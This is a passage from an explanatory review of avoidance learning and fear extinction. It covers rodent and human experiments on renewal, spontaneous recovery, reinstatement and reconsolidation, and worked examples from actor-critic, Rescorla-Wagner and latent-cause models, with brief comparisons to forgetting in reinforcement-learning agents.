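The effort of jumping is enough to make the habit fade once the shock is off. If the effort of a jump counts as −0.05, the signal's value settles at −0.05 instead of 0, and the tendency to jump rises by 0.95 in total. If the rat then fails to jump and nothing happens, the outcome of 0 is better than the critic's prediction of −0.05, and the positive error of 0.05 strengthens staying by 0.005. The signal's value also rises to −0.045, so the next few jumps turn out slightly worse than predicted, which weakens the tendency to jump.

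As those jumps bring the signal's value back to −0.05, they lower the tendency to jump by another 0.005. Each failure to jump therefore narrows the gap between jumping and staying by 0.01, so closing a gap of 0.95 takes 95 failures. Since a well-trained animal rarely fails to jump, avoidance will persist for a long time before it fades, much as it did in the rodents.

If the shock is still on, failing to jump has an outcome of −1. The error is then −0.95, which weakens staying by 0.095, 19 times as much as a harmless failure strengthens it. The habit of jumping holds as long as a shock follows more than about one failure in 20. Above that rate, jumping is also the better choice, since a 5% chance of losing 1 is an average loss of 0.05, the same as the loss from a jump.

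This balance depends on harm arriving often enough for the animal to experience it. Suppose the harm is 100 times worse but follows only one failure to jump in 1,000. The average loss from staying is 0.1, twice the loss from jumping, so the animal should keep jumping. But if its habit is as strong as in the example, 95 harmless failures are enough to end it, and the animal has a 91% chance of getting through that many unharmed. A learner that forms its habits this way can abandon a worthwhile precaution because nothing has gone wrong yet.

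### Where the model's habit is less secure

Whether the habit lasts also depends on how the actor updates. In Myers and colleagues' version, every lever press moves the tendency to press part of the way toward the latest prediction error. Once the errors are close to zero, each press shrinks the tendency by 0.5%, so it would halve after about 138 presses even if the rat never missed a trial.

An agent can also lose the avoidance habit through interference from shared weights. The worked example leaves this out, so it does not show that an artificial actor-critic will keep its avoidance. The agent that kept attempting catastrophes in Pong used A3C, an actor-critic method.

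The model of Myers and colleagues explains warm-up without any loss of learning. Its actor slightly favours whatever it has done recently, and this preference fades by 5% at each step. Between sessions, the simulated rat spends thousands of steps in its home cage, where there is no lever. When it returns, the preference for its recent actions makes it less likely to press the lever until it has done so a few times. Setting the preference to zero, as in the Wistar-Kyoto simulation, eliminates warm-up.

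The model predicted that this difference between the strains would persist if sessions were held daily instead of every two days. Myers and colleagues tested eight rats of each strain and found that it did. However, the unobserved events in the home cage remain a hypothesis. If the model is right, warm-up resembles catastrophic forgetting in that other experience interferes with the learned response, but differs in that the response is intact and returns within minutes, even without a new shock.

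Lloyd and Dayan review evidence that the brain may work in a similar way. In rats that could avoid a shock, dopamine in one part of the striatum rose on successful trials and fell on failed ones, as a prediction error should. Animals given drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors can still learn that a signal is dangerous but are worse at learning the avoidance response, which suggests that the two kinds of learning use separate systems. However, the drugs may also increase freezing, which would keep a rat from jumping even if it had learned to.

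A more basic problem is that the model's simplest form can't explain why blocking the jump brings back the dogs' fear if the signal has lost all its negative value. Moutoussis and colleagues solve this by dividing the time after the signal into several states. A rat that jumps at once never reaches the later states, so they keep their aversive values. If a barrier blocks the jump, the animal has to pass through those states, and fear returns. In their simulation, fast jumping almost stopped the later states' values from changing, which is how reinforcement learning would describe anxiety conservation.

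### What the animal expects

Some experiments suggest that avoidance also depends on what the animal expects to happen. In one that Lloyd and Dayan describe, researchers shocked rats that had been given morphine or amphetamine, which dulled the pain. The rats later jumped to avoid the shock less often. Jumping had had no new consequences in the meantime, so a stored tendency to jump should not have changed. The rats must have jumped less because they now expected the shock to hurt less.

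This result is consistent with Seligman and Johnston's theory, in which an animal that keeps jumping never finds out what would happen if it stayed. The theory keeps Mowrer's Pavlovian fear as a separate component but does not explain how fear and expectation are related. Lovibond's later model treats fear as a consequence of expecting harm. In this model, a dog at the barrier is calm while it can jump because it expects no shock. When something blocks the jump, the dog expects a shock and becomes afraid.

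In an experiment reviewed by Krypotos and colleagues, De Houwer and colleagues measured such expectations in people. Two stimuli always came with a shock until participants learned to cancel it by pressing the right key for each. In a final test without shocks, participants rated a shock as more likely when the key was unavailable than when they could use it. Avoiding the shocks had evidently not taught them that the stimuli were harmless.

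Expectancy theories explain the persistent dogs better than they explain the rodents, whose jumps gradually slowed. When shocks are frequent, a rational learner can conclude that the danger has probably gone after failing to jump only a couple of times without being shocked, as calculated earlier. Such an animal should jump promptly for a long time and then stop rather suddenly. But if many animals stopped suddenly at different times, their average would also decline gradually, so a gradual decline in a group does not rule out expectancy theories.

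Avoidance in anxiety disorders is even harder to explain, because it can grow while nothing bad happens. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance alone cannot explain this growth, because the false belief should weaken whenever someone doesn't avoid the situation and comes to no harm. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test in experiments, that anxious people may count a harmless outcome as a narrow escape. Someone who feels anxious in a café and leaves unharmed may conclude that something bad almost happened, and so fear the café more.

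### Who gets the credit for the missing shock

If an animal credits its jump for the missing shock, the warning signal can stay frightening. Psychologists call this protection from extinction.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of Pavlovian learning, explains how an animal can keep avoiding a shock it no longer receives. The model adds up the predictions from everything present on a trial, then adjusts each one in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the total and the shock received. Suppose that a tone predicts one shock, scored +1, and that the rat has learned that jumping prevents it, scored −1. The total is 0 and no shock comes, so the error is 0 and the tone stays as frightening as before for as long as the rat keeps jumping.

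The result is different if the shock stops before the rat has learned what the jump does, as it did in the rodent data. The tone starts at +1 and the jump at 0, so the rat expects a shock that doesn't come. With equal learning rates, the tone and the jump share the correction equally, and the tone settles at +0.5 and the jump at −0.5. The rat keeps half of its fear of the tone, even though no jump has ever prevented a shock.

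In this model the jump acts as a safety signal, a cue that predicts that an expected unpleasant event will not happen. Rescorla and LoLordo showed that such cues directly affect avoidance. Their dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that had been paired with shock, but held back when they heard another tone that had been paired with the absence of shock. Safety signals are also rewarding. A rat that jumps sees the other side of the box and feels itself land, and if it has learned to associate these sensations with safety, they can strengthen the jump. This explains how animals learn to avoid shock even when the warning signal continues after they jump. Mowrer's theory cannot explain this, because the jump does not let them escape the signal.

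Something similar can happen in therapy. A person who fears panic attacks on aeroplanes may manage to fly with tranquillisers in their pocket. Krypotos and colleagues point out that the person may then credit the pills for the calm flight and go on believing that flying without them is dangerous.

Removing the response, or the pills, removes the protection. If the rat can't jump, the tone still predicts a shock (+1) but none comes, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, fear of the tone falls below 0.1 after 22 such trials. This is the basis of response prevention, in which a therapist or experimenter exposes the learner to the feared signal while blocking avoidance. Krypotos and colleagues report that it reduces later avoidance more than exposure alone does. The gain may not last, because extinguished fear can return in a new place or after a delay.

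### When avoidance has a price

Protection from extinction does not always occur. López-Moraga and colleagues looked for it in the rats that had to give up food to reach a safe platform. They paired each of these rats with a yoked partner, which had no platform and received shocks on the same trials as the first rat. The two groups therefore experienced the same tones and shocks, and differed only in their control over the shocks.

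In one experiment, the researchers removed the platform during four days of extinction, which amounts to response prevention. In another, they left it in place for the rats that had used it. In a third, they began with ordinary fear conditioning to make both groups more afraid, and shortened extinction to two days. In all three, freezing and the suppression of lever pressing declined in broadly the same way in the rats with a history of avoidance and in their partners. The few differences were inconsistent, but they suggested slightly faster extinction in the avoiders.

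López-Moraga and colleagues suggest that a realistic drawback to avoidance, such as losing access to food, prevents avoidance from interfering with extinction. This may be because a hungry rat has a reason to leave the platform while the tone is still sounding. If it leaves and no shock comes, it can't credit the platform for its safety, so it learns that the tone is harmless. But the experiments used only about 12 rats per group, all male, and could have missed a moderate effect of avoidance on extinction.

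### Losses rarer than one in a hundred

The shocks in these experiments were common before they stopped. *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* is unusual because it tested rats on losses that occurred less than 1% of the time. Twenty rats chose among four ports that delivered sugar pellets or delays during which they could earn nothing. Two ports could occasionally impose a 240-second delay, and two could occasionally deliver 80 pellets at once. A rat could avoid the extreme delay only by accepting longer delays on ordinary trials. Each rat completed 41 sessions of about 120 choices.

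Thirteen of the 20 rats almost completely avoided the ports with the extreme delay but sought the extreme reward only part of the time. Experiencing the extreme delay made rats somewhat more cautious over their next ten choices, while the extreme reward had little effect. For most of the 13, the best-fitting learning model applied a fixed penalty to ports where the extreme delay could occur, rather than including the delay in each port's running average. Unlike an average, a fixed penalty does not shrink after a run of ordinary outcomes, so the rats' caution could last even though they almost never experienced the delay.

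A reviewer disputes this interpretation in comments published with the paper. The ports with extreme outcomes also had more variable outcomes overall, including less extreme losses on about one visit in 20. Rats could have been avoiding these more common losses, which would have kept reminding them of the danger. The model's fixed penalty does not show which losses the rats were avoiding, because it only lowers the appeal of two ports.

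The reviewer also objected that the researchers had assigned the two options without the extreme delay to the ports that the rats preferred during training. Many rats made around 90% of their choices at those ports, and this may have been partly because they liked the positions. The researchers reply that the rats had long experience of every option and did not settle on a single port. This shows that the rats could use the other ports, but it doesn't explain why they preferred the ones they did.

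Four rats experienced the extreme delay only once. The researchers argue against a hot stove effect because every rat kept working throughout the study. The reviewer replies that the effect concerns avoiding one option after a bad experience with it, which a rat can do while still working on the task. Early bad luck at a port could therefore look like a special sensitivity to rare losses. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need ports that differ only in the extreme delay, with their positions assigned at random.

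## What extinction does to a fear memory

An animal can stop showing fear of a warning signal in three ways: it may go a long time without meeting the signal, go through extinction, or learn something else that interferes with the earlier lesson. Any of these could leave a rat sitting calmly through a tone, so its calm behaviour alone doesn't show how much of the fear memory is left. To find out, psychologists change the conditions and check whether the fear comes back.

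### Time without reminders

Time alone does little to weaken a fear memory. Gale and colleagues (2004) paired a tone with shock ten times, waited 16 months, most of a rat's adult life, and then paired a different tone with shock in a new place. They measured fear by the share of time a rat spent freezing, which means staying motionless apart from breathing. Healthy rats froze about as much to the old tone as to the new one. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, froze much less to both tones. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* (2008) cites this work as evidence that the basolateral amygdala stores fear memories for a rat's lifetime.

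Fear without extinction also barely changes over shorter periods. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* (2016), rats that had learned to fear a tone and received no extinction training froze more than 80% of the time in a first test and about as much in a second test 20 days later.

Constant freezing doesn't prove that the rat's expectation is constant, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a rat's belief that the shock generator is on should fall to 0.30 after thirty days without news. A rat that puts the chance of a shock at 30% still has good reason to freeze.

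Learning about other things also seems to do limited damage to a fear memory. When Gale's rats learned to fear a second tone, they kept their fear of the first, whereas the DQN that moved to a second room lost its skill in the first. This comparison favors the rats, because both tones called for the same response. A harder test is counterconditioning, which pairs the old warning signal with something pleasant. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) describes an experiment in which counterconditioning made no difference to how much fear returned, on the same day or a week later.

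### Fear that depends on the room

Renewal is the return of extinguished fear when an animal meets the signal outside the context where extinction took place. Bouton and Bolles demonstrated it in 1979, and Bouton and King (1983) ran what became a standard version. Their rats first received a signal paired with shock in one chamber, context A. One group then had extinction in A, a second had it in a different chamber, context B, and a third had none. The researchers then tested all the rats in A, measuring fear by how much the signal reduced the hungry rats' lever pressing for food.

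During extinction, fear fell about equally fast in both chambers. In the final test, the rats that had extinction in A kept pressing, while those that had it in B stopped pressing again. Moving from A to B had not weakened the original fear, but moving from B back to A undid much of the extinction.

Fear of the signal returns even outside chamber A, where the rats had been shocked, so its return does not require fear of the chamber to add to a faint remaining fear of the signal. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, rats received tone-shock pairings in A and extinction in B. One experiment tested them in A and another in a third context, C. Fear returned strongly in both, whether extinction began one day or 27 days after conditioning.

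The rats' fear in C is hard to reconcile with erasure. If extinction had erased the link between tone and shock, the tone would not have frightened them in any room. The room itself could not have caused the fear, because the rats had never been shocked there. They had also never heard the tone in C before the test, so they had learned nothing new about it there. The fear must have come from a memory that was still present, though not expressed, at the end of extinction in B.

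Extinguished fear can return in a new place, even one with no connection to shock. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats learned to fear a sound and then stopped fearing it in the same place, but froze again when they heard it somewhere else. Leaving the place where extinction occurred was enough to bring the fear back.

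### Fear that returns with time

Spontaneous recovery is the oldest of these findings. Dogs that had learned to salivate to a metronome because food followed it stopped salivating when the food no longer came. After a break of minutes to hours, they salivated to the metronome again without new training, so they could not have forgotten the original lesson.

Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, measured how quickly fear returns after extinction. Quirk gave rats seven tone-shock pairings and, an hour later, 20 extinction trials, then tested them after 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days. Freezing rose gradually with the delay and was back to 100% by day 10. A comparison with rats that had no extinction trials ruled out the possibility that fear was growing over those days regardless of extinction.

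When Quirk put the rats whose fear had returned through extinction again, their fear fell faster than it had the first time. So the rats had kept some memory of extinction, even though they had behaved as if it had never happened. Quirk concludes that separate systems learn fear and extinction, and that each can hold a long-term memory.

Fear also returns when the gap between conditioning and extinction is longer than an hour. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* (2017), rats began extinction a day after conditioning. They were tested the following day to see whether they had retained extinction, and again one to four weeks later. Here too, extinction suppressed fear only temporarily.

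More extinction weakens recovery but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Anselme and Güntürkün report recovery in rats even after more than a hundred extinction attempts, though it weakens with each repetition. Results in people are less consistent. In one experiment covered by the 2026 review of human experiments, far more fear returned after a week than on the same day, but others found no significant return after 48 hours.

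### A shock without the tone, and the tone with a new shock

Reinstatement is the return of extinguished fear after the animal meets the aversive event again without the signal. In the classic demonstration by Rescorla and Heth (1975), rats learned to fear a signal and then went through extinction. Some of them then received shocks without the signal, and these rats were more afraid than the others when the signal came on again. The extra shocks could not have taught them that the signal was dangerous, because it was absent during those shocks.

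Rescorla and Heth suggested that extinction weakens the animal's memory of the shock itself, and that new shocks restore it. Bouton and Bolles instead proposed that the new shocks make the rat afraid of the room, and that this fear brings back fear of the signal.

Bouton and colleagues (2006) review evidence that favours the explanation based on the room. Fear of the signal doesn't return if the shocks occur in an irrelevant place, or if the rat then spends a long time in the room where they occurred without being shocked again. The more a rat fears the room, the more its fear of the signal returns. A restored memory of the shock should affect the rat in any room, so it would not explain this pattern.

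The fourth effect is rapid reacquisition. When researchers pair the signal with shock again, the animal may relearn its fear in fewer trials than it first needed. Williams, Kim and Lattal (2019) found this in rats that had learned to fear a chamber rather than a tone (*Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*).

Fast relearning is weaker evidence than renewal that the whole memory survives extinction, because an animal that kept only 20% of the memory would still have a head start. Relearning also isn't always fast. In experiments published in 1986, Bouton found that after a long period of extinction, rats relearned fear of a signal more slowly than other rats learned to fear a new one. If extinction only removed fear, relearning should have been no slower than learning about a new signal. The slow relearning suggests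 that the rats had also learned something during extinction that interfered with it.

### A signal with two meanings

Bouton (2002), in *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning*, explains all four effects by comparing the extinguished signal to an ambiguous word. People react differently to a shout of "Fire!" in a cinema than in a shooting gallery, because the setting determines what it means. After being paired with shock, a tone at first means only danger. Extinction adds a second meaning, safety, and the rat uses the current context to decide between them.

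After extinction, the tone has two meanings for the rat, danger and safety. The rat treats the tone as dangerous nearly everywhere, but as safe only in conditions that resemble those of extinction. Fear therefore returns when the rat leaves the room where extinction took place. Time can act as a context too, so fear can return after a long delay even in the same room. A recent shock can bring fear back by reminding the rat of the conditions in which the tone was dangerous. This dependence on context can also explain slow relearning, because a rat that has heard the tone many times without shock may go on treating it as safe when shocks follow it again in the same room.

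The second meaning may depend more on context because the animal starts paying attention to its surroundings only when the shocks stop. While shocks reliably follow the tone, the animal needs only the tone to predict them. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a theory in which the first missing shock surprises the animal, and it searches its surroundings for a reason. It then stores the new lesson together with what it notices, such as a change in the room or some other feature of it.

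On this account, extinction is a form of interference, since a later lesson keeps an earlier one from affecting behaviour. The earlier lesson is still stored, though, and a change of room is enough to bring it back without new shocks, an effect called renewal. This differs from catastrophic forgetting in a network, where an agent whose value estimates for a cliff edge have been overwritten has no stored lesson to recover.

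The account also helps explain why exposure therapy can fail after it has seemed to work. Anselme and Güntürkün report that roughly 19% to 62% of patients who benefit at first later relapse. Many relapses happen in settings unlike the one where therapy took place. For example, a patient who learned in a clinic that spiders are harmless may still fear them in a cellar.

### Why danger might generalise further than safety

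An animal may have good reason to apply a lesson about danger more widely than a lesson about safety. Suppose that a rat loses a meal worth 1 unit by freezing, but suffers 100 units of harm by ignoring a real danger. If freezing prevents that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%.

Suppose the rat has heard a tone with shocks in A and without them in B, and now hears it for the first time in C. The shocks may have stopped everywhere, or only B may be safe. Even if the rat gives the second possibility just a 5% chance, ignoring the tone has an expected loss of 5, so it should freeze. More harmless trials in B would not help it decide, because there would be no shock there under either possibility, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for a successful jump.

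The rat was shocked only in A, so the evidence gives it equal reason to expect C to be dangerous like A or safe like B. It leans toward fear because missing a danger is more harmful than reacting to a false alarm. If the two mistakes were about equally harmful, the rat would have no reason to favour the first lesson over the second.

Anselme and Güntürkün argue more broadly, mainly from how animals search for food, that natural selection has never favoured permanent suppression of a learned response. Bumblebees and hummingbirds leave a flower when its nectar runs out but return after it has had time to refill, which resembles spontaneous recovery. In the wild, an old association often becomes useful again, so an animal that erased it would be worse off. Checking again takes little effort and may yield plenty of food. Anselme and Güntürkün also note that full extinction in the laboratory can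 take hundreds of trials.

Other examples involve danger. Trinidad guppies feed on mosquito larvae near the surface, retreat to deeper water when an artificial bird of prey passes over, and go back up once it has gone. Mallard ducklings that had become less responsive to alarm calls froze readily again after hearing distress calls.

Extinguished responses to food return in much the same way as extinguished fear, so the serious harm from a missed danger can't be the whole explanation. In both cases, acting on the old association does little harm compared with wrongly ignoring it. A bee loses little by visiting an empty flower, and a rat loses little by freezing unnecessarily for a few seconds.

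The attention theory's explanation doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be. If surprise makes animals notice their surroundings, then what they learn afterward about either food or shock will depend on context. The two explanations are compatible, since evolution may have produced this pattern of attention because it benefits animals, although renewal alone can't establish that.

A comparison between species would be a better test. Anselme and Güntürkün predict strong spontaneous recovery or renewal in animals that feed on renewable sources, such as nectar. They expect less in desert rodents that search for wind-blown seeds, because a place where the rodents once found seeds is not especially likely to have more later. Finding no such difference would count against their theory. The danger argument similarly implies that fear should be more likely to return when the original harm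 was more severe or when freezing does the animal less harm.

### Where the brain holds fear and its inhibition

The usual account of fear in the brain also involves two memories. *Emotional Perseveration* describes extinction as the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, coming to inhibit fear processes in the amygdala. The hippocampus, which represents places and contexts, is thought to supply information about where the animal is. *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* (Plas, Tuna and colleagues, 2024) reviews these circuits in rodents, particularly the hippocampus and the middle part of the prefrontal cortex.

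Recordings by Milad and Quirk (2002) support the idea of a prefrontal brake. In rats, neurons in the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, did not respond to the tone during conditioning or extinction, but did respond the next day, when the rats were remembering extinction. The more strongly these neurons responded, the less freezing had recovered. Neurons in the neighbouring prelimbic cortex showed no such change.

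Besides inhibiting fear, the prefrontal cortex permanently stores old fear memories in connections between its neurons, according to a mouse study at the University of California, Riverside, described in Pittalwala's *How the brain stores remote fear memory* (2022). The amygdala may also have a lasting role, since damage to it weakened even the 16-month-old fears in Gale's rats.

### Whether extinction also weakens the original memory

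Milad and Quirk (2011) regard the four return effects together as strong evidence that extinction does not erase the original association. But the effects can't show that extinction leaves it completely intact. Freezing recovered fully in Quirk's rats, but a somewhat weaker memory might have produced the same amount of freezing.

The Riverside study found that the connections between the prefrontal neurons storing a fear memory grew stronger as the memory aged, and that extinction of the old memory weakened them again. This weakening is consistent with partial erasure, but it doesn't show how much of the memory is lost, because other connections, including those in the amygdala, may still hold it.

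More intense extinction might remove more of the original fear memory. The 2008 review that cites Gale's experiment also describes rats that learned to avoid a place where they had been shocked. Researchers did not readily see spontaneous recovery when they increased the time the rats spent there without shock. But this could also mean that the rats had formed a stronger memory of safety. The return of fear proves that some of the original memory survived, but the memory could also survive without fear returning if nobody has found the right reminder.

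Researchers have also tried to change the original memory while the animal is recalling it. According to the theory of reconsolidation, recalling a memory can make it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again. Using this idea, Monfils and colleagues (2009) played rats the feared tone once as a reminder, waited ten minutes or an hour, and then carried out ordinary extinction. A month later, fear had not returned in these rats, but it had in rats that had no reminder or had one six hours before extinction. If the reminder made the memory unstable, the harmless tones that followed could have rewritten it.

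In *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect*, Cahill and Milton (2019) set out two explanations for such results. Extinction after a reminder may alter the original memory, or the reminder may strengthen the extinction memory. Either would reduce fear in later tests, so behaviour alone can't easily distinguish them. They propose comparing the chemical signals in the brain during reconsolidation, ordinary extinction and extinction after a reminder.

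Reversing the order of the reminder and extinction can help separate the explanations. The 2016 rat study compared a reminder before extinction, a reminder after extinction, ordinary extinction, and extinction immediately after conditioning. Only the rats that had ordinary extinction showed spontaneous recovery. A reminder given after extinction cannot have made the fear memory unstable before extinction, so this result favours stronger extinction as the explanation, at least for the rats reminded afterwards.

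The lasting effect of immediate extinction also fits poorly with Quirk's finding that fear recovered completely when extinction came an hour after conditioning. Small differences in timing may matter a lot, or the effect may vary between laboratories.

The reminder procedure has produced different results in different laboratories. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* offers one reason. It found that the procedure reduced spontaneous recovery and slowed relearning only if the reminder first made the memory unstable, which not every reminder does. Ferrara, Kwapis and Trask (2023), in *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction*, add that the amount of exposure matters, because a few presentations of the signal can start reconsolidation, while many produce extinction. The two processes differ in the brain.

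Extinction alone may not stop old fears from returning. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020), mice with a month-old fear spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena two hours before a reminder and extinction. They later showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. The groups contained only nine or ten mice, and the result doesn't show whether the fear memory itself was gone.

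These conditions could explain the failures, but they also make the theory harder to test. If researchers infer that a reminder made the memory unstable only when fear does not return, no failed experiment can count against the theory. They need a separate sign of instability that they can measure before they know whether fear will return.

In people, a reminder before extinction does not always reduce the return of fear. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* (2020) used virtual reality to teach 40 people to fear a particular setting, then gave only some of them a reminder before extinction. When the researchers measured how strongly the participants startled the next day, fear had returned to a similar extent in both groups.

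## Models of why extinguished fear returns

If fear returns after extinction, some of the original learning must have survived. Mathematical models explain this survival in two main ways. The animal may attribute part of the shock's absence to the room where extinction happens, so the tone loses only some of its link to the shock. Alternatively, the animal may treat the harmless tones as a new situation and learn about them separately. Each account implies conditions under which new experience would overwrite the old learning, and experimenters have tested some of these conditions.

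### What the room absorbs

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which explained earlier how a jump can protect fear of a tone, gives each cue an associative strength, V. This measures how strongly the cue predicts the shock. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the outcome (1 for a shock, 0 for no shock), and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The learning rate α is higher for more noticeable cues.

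If the tone is the only cue, the rule predicts that extinction erases the fear, because harmless trials keep lowering the tone's associative strength toward 0. No fear would be left to return, so many psychologists have concluded that the rule can't explain renewal.

But a rat also perceives the room. Suppose the tone starts at 1, extinction takes place in a new room that starts at 0, and α is 0.1 for both. On the first harmless trial the total prediction is 1, so each cue loses 0.1, which leaves the tone at 0.9 and the room at −0.1. The total is now 0.8, so each loses 0.08 on the next trial. They settle at 0.5 and −0.5, where the total is 0 and further trials in that room change nothing. The rat is then calm when it hears the tone there. In a neutral room, which contributes 0, the total is 0.5, so fear returns.

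The more salient the tone is relative to the room, the more strength it loses. If it is three times as salient, it accounts for three quarters of the total loss and ends at 0.25.

The example requires one change to the original rule. Between tones, the rat sits in the room without being shocked. The room alone predicts −0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the original rule would raise the room's strength back toward 0, and later tones would then wear away the rest of the fear. Some newer versions don't let the prediction fall below 0, since a rat can't receive less than no shock. The room alone then produces no error and keeps its strength of −0.5. An experiment by Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla supports this change. After they repeatedly presented a safety cue alone, it still reduced fear as effectively as a similar cue they had not presented alone.

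### Extending the rule to shocks and delays

The same arithmetic accounts for reinstatement. If the rat receives two shocks in the extinction room without the tone, each shock raises the room's strength by 0.1, so the strength goes from −0.5 to −0.3. The shock prediction for the tone in that room then rises from 0 to 0.2. Shocks in a different room don't change this room's strength, which fits the finding that reinstatement depends on where the extra shocks occur.

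Explaining spontaneous recovery takes another assumption, because the rule leaves all strengths unchanged while the rat is in its home cage. Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues (2024), in *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery*, credit Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) with the proposal that inhibitory (negative) associations decay faster than others. If negative strengths shrink by 5% a day and positive ones don't shrink, then after 14 days the room's strength is −0.24 and the tone predicts 0.26. After 30 days the tone predicts 0.39.

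This assumption has some independent support. Hendersen trained animals to fear one cue and to treat another as a sign of safety. After 35 days they feared the first cue as much as other animals did after one day, but the safety cue reduced their fear less. The assumption also leads to a prediction that researchers had not tested when they proposed it. In a third room the tone predicts 0.5 as soon as extinction ends, so a delay should add little fear there, and fear should recover over time mainly in the room where extinction took place.

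Under the same rule, extinction should last better if it is repeated in different rooms. Each new room starts at 0, so the tone's remaining strength produces an error again. Extinction in a second room halves the tone's strength from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third room reduces it to 0.125. Rats do show less renewal after extinction in three rooms than after extinction in one.

The model still can't explain some results. Suppose rats undergo extinction to a tone in room B and to a light in room C, and researchers then test the tone in C and the light in B. Both rooms are at −0.5, so each should cancel the fear of either signal, yet fear returns. Modellers can fix this by treating "tone in room B" as a separate cue. But then part of the original fear should be attached to "tone in room A", and fear should drop as soon as the rat hears the tone anywhere else. In Bouton and King's experiment, however,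 fear fell about equally fast in the old chamber and the new one.

A second difficulty is that when two signals undergo extinction in the same room at different times, rats tested on both show more recovery to the one extinguished earlier. In the model, the decaying inhibition is tied to the room, so it should affect both signals equally.

### Assigning each trial to a hidden cause

Latent-cause models assume that the learner tries to work out which hidden situation, or latent cause, produced each trial. The learner may assign a trial to a cause it already knows or to a new one, and the trial changes the learner's estimates only for that cause.

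Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, describe the standard prior for these models. After n trials,

probability of an old cause = trials already assigned to it / (n + c)

probability of a new cause = c / (n + c)

The concentration c sets how readily the learner expects new causes. The learner multiplies each cause's prior probability by how well that cause predicts the current trial. Berwian and colleagues estimate a cause's shock probability as (a + shocks) / (2a + trials), where a describes what the learner expected beforehand. With a = 1, the learner starts out treating every shock probability as equally plausible.

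Take c = 1 and a = 1, and suppose a rat has had ten tones, all with shocks, and has assigned them to one cause. That cause now has an estimated shock probability of 11/12, so it gives a harmless tone a probability of only 1/12. A new cause gives it 1/2. When a harmless tone comes, the two explanations have these weights:

old cause: 10/11 × 1/12 = 0.0758

new cause: 1/11 × 1/2 = 0.0455

The new cause therefore has a posterior probability of 0.0455 / (0.0758 + 0.0455) = 0.375. If only six of the ten tones had come with shocks, the old cause would give a harmless tone a probability of 5/12, and the new cause's posterior probability would be about 0.11.

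A posterior of 0.375 for a new cause still favours the old one, so an abrupt switch to safety doesn't lead the learner to infer a second cause in this example. With these settings, more harmless tones don't change that. After ten of them, a single cause for all 20 trials is about 29 times as probable as one cause for the shocks and another for the harmless tones. The outcome depends on how the learner expects causes to behave. If it expects them to produce shocks almost always or almost never, with a = 0.1, the first harmless tone after ten shocks gives the new cause a posterior of 0.84. If only six of the ten earlier tones came with shocks, the posterior stays at 0.11.

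This assignment determines whether the old memory changes. If the rat assigns ten harmless tones to a new cause, its estimate of the probability of shock under the old cause stays at 11/12, or 0.92. If it assigns them to the old cause, the estimate falls to 11/22, or 0.5. An abrupt change to safety can therefore lead a learner to form a new memory and leave the old one intact, whereas a learner that has already experienced a mix of shock and safety tends to revise its existing memory.

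Fear returns when the learner again thinks that the dangerous cause is active. A new shock is strong evidence that it is. After a long delay, the safe cause loses the advantage of being more recent than the dangerous one, which produces spontaneous recovery.

Berwian and colleagues fitted such models to data from 213 online participants. Participants saw a picture of a moon that was paired with a scream half the time, then saw it 18 times without the scream. After a different task lasting about 15 minutes, 127 participants expected the scream after the moon noticeably more than they had at the end of extinction, but showed no such increase for a control picture. In the model that best matched the group's behaviour, memories of harmless causes faded faster than memories of causes linked to the scream.

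The results for individuals were less clear. A simpler model, in which all causes fade at the same rate, was the better choice for 151 of the 213 people, and the winning model predicted recovery in only about half of those who showed it. Berwian and colleagues also note that their data can't distinguish their explanation from faster decay of inhibition, though in both explanations the memory of danger outlasts the memory of safety.

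### Fading out the shock

If large surprises start new memories, smaller ones should revise the old memory. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* by making shocks rarer instead of stopping them at once. All the rats first received three tone-shock pairings. The next day they all heard 24 tones, the last nine without shocks. The standard group received no shocks that day. The gradual group received five at lengthening intervals, and the gradual reverse group received five at intervals that mostly shortened.

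One experiment tested spontaneous recovery after 30 days in 47 rats. Another tested reinstatement in 32 rats the day after they received two shocks without the tone. The table compares average freezing during the last four extinction tones with freezing at the test.

| Group | Tones with shock | Before and after 30 days | Before and after extra shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
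| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

Fear returned least in the gradual group in both experiments, even though those rats had received more shocks than the standard group. The gradual reverse group had received as many shocks as the gradual group, but its fear returned more, so the order of the shocks must matter as well as their number.

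The reinstatement result is stronger than the 30-day result, because freezing in the standard group rose by only four percentage points over the 30 days, which left little recovery to prevent. But in the reinstatement test, rats in the gradual group also froze less before the tone came on, so some of their advantage may reflect less fear of the box.

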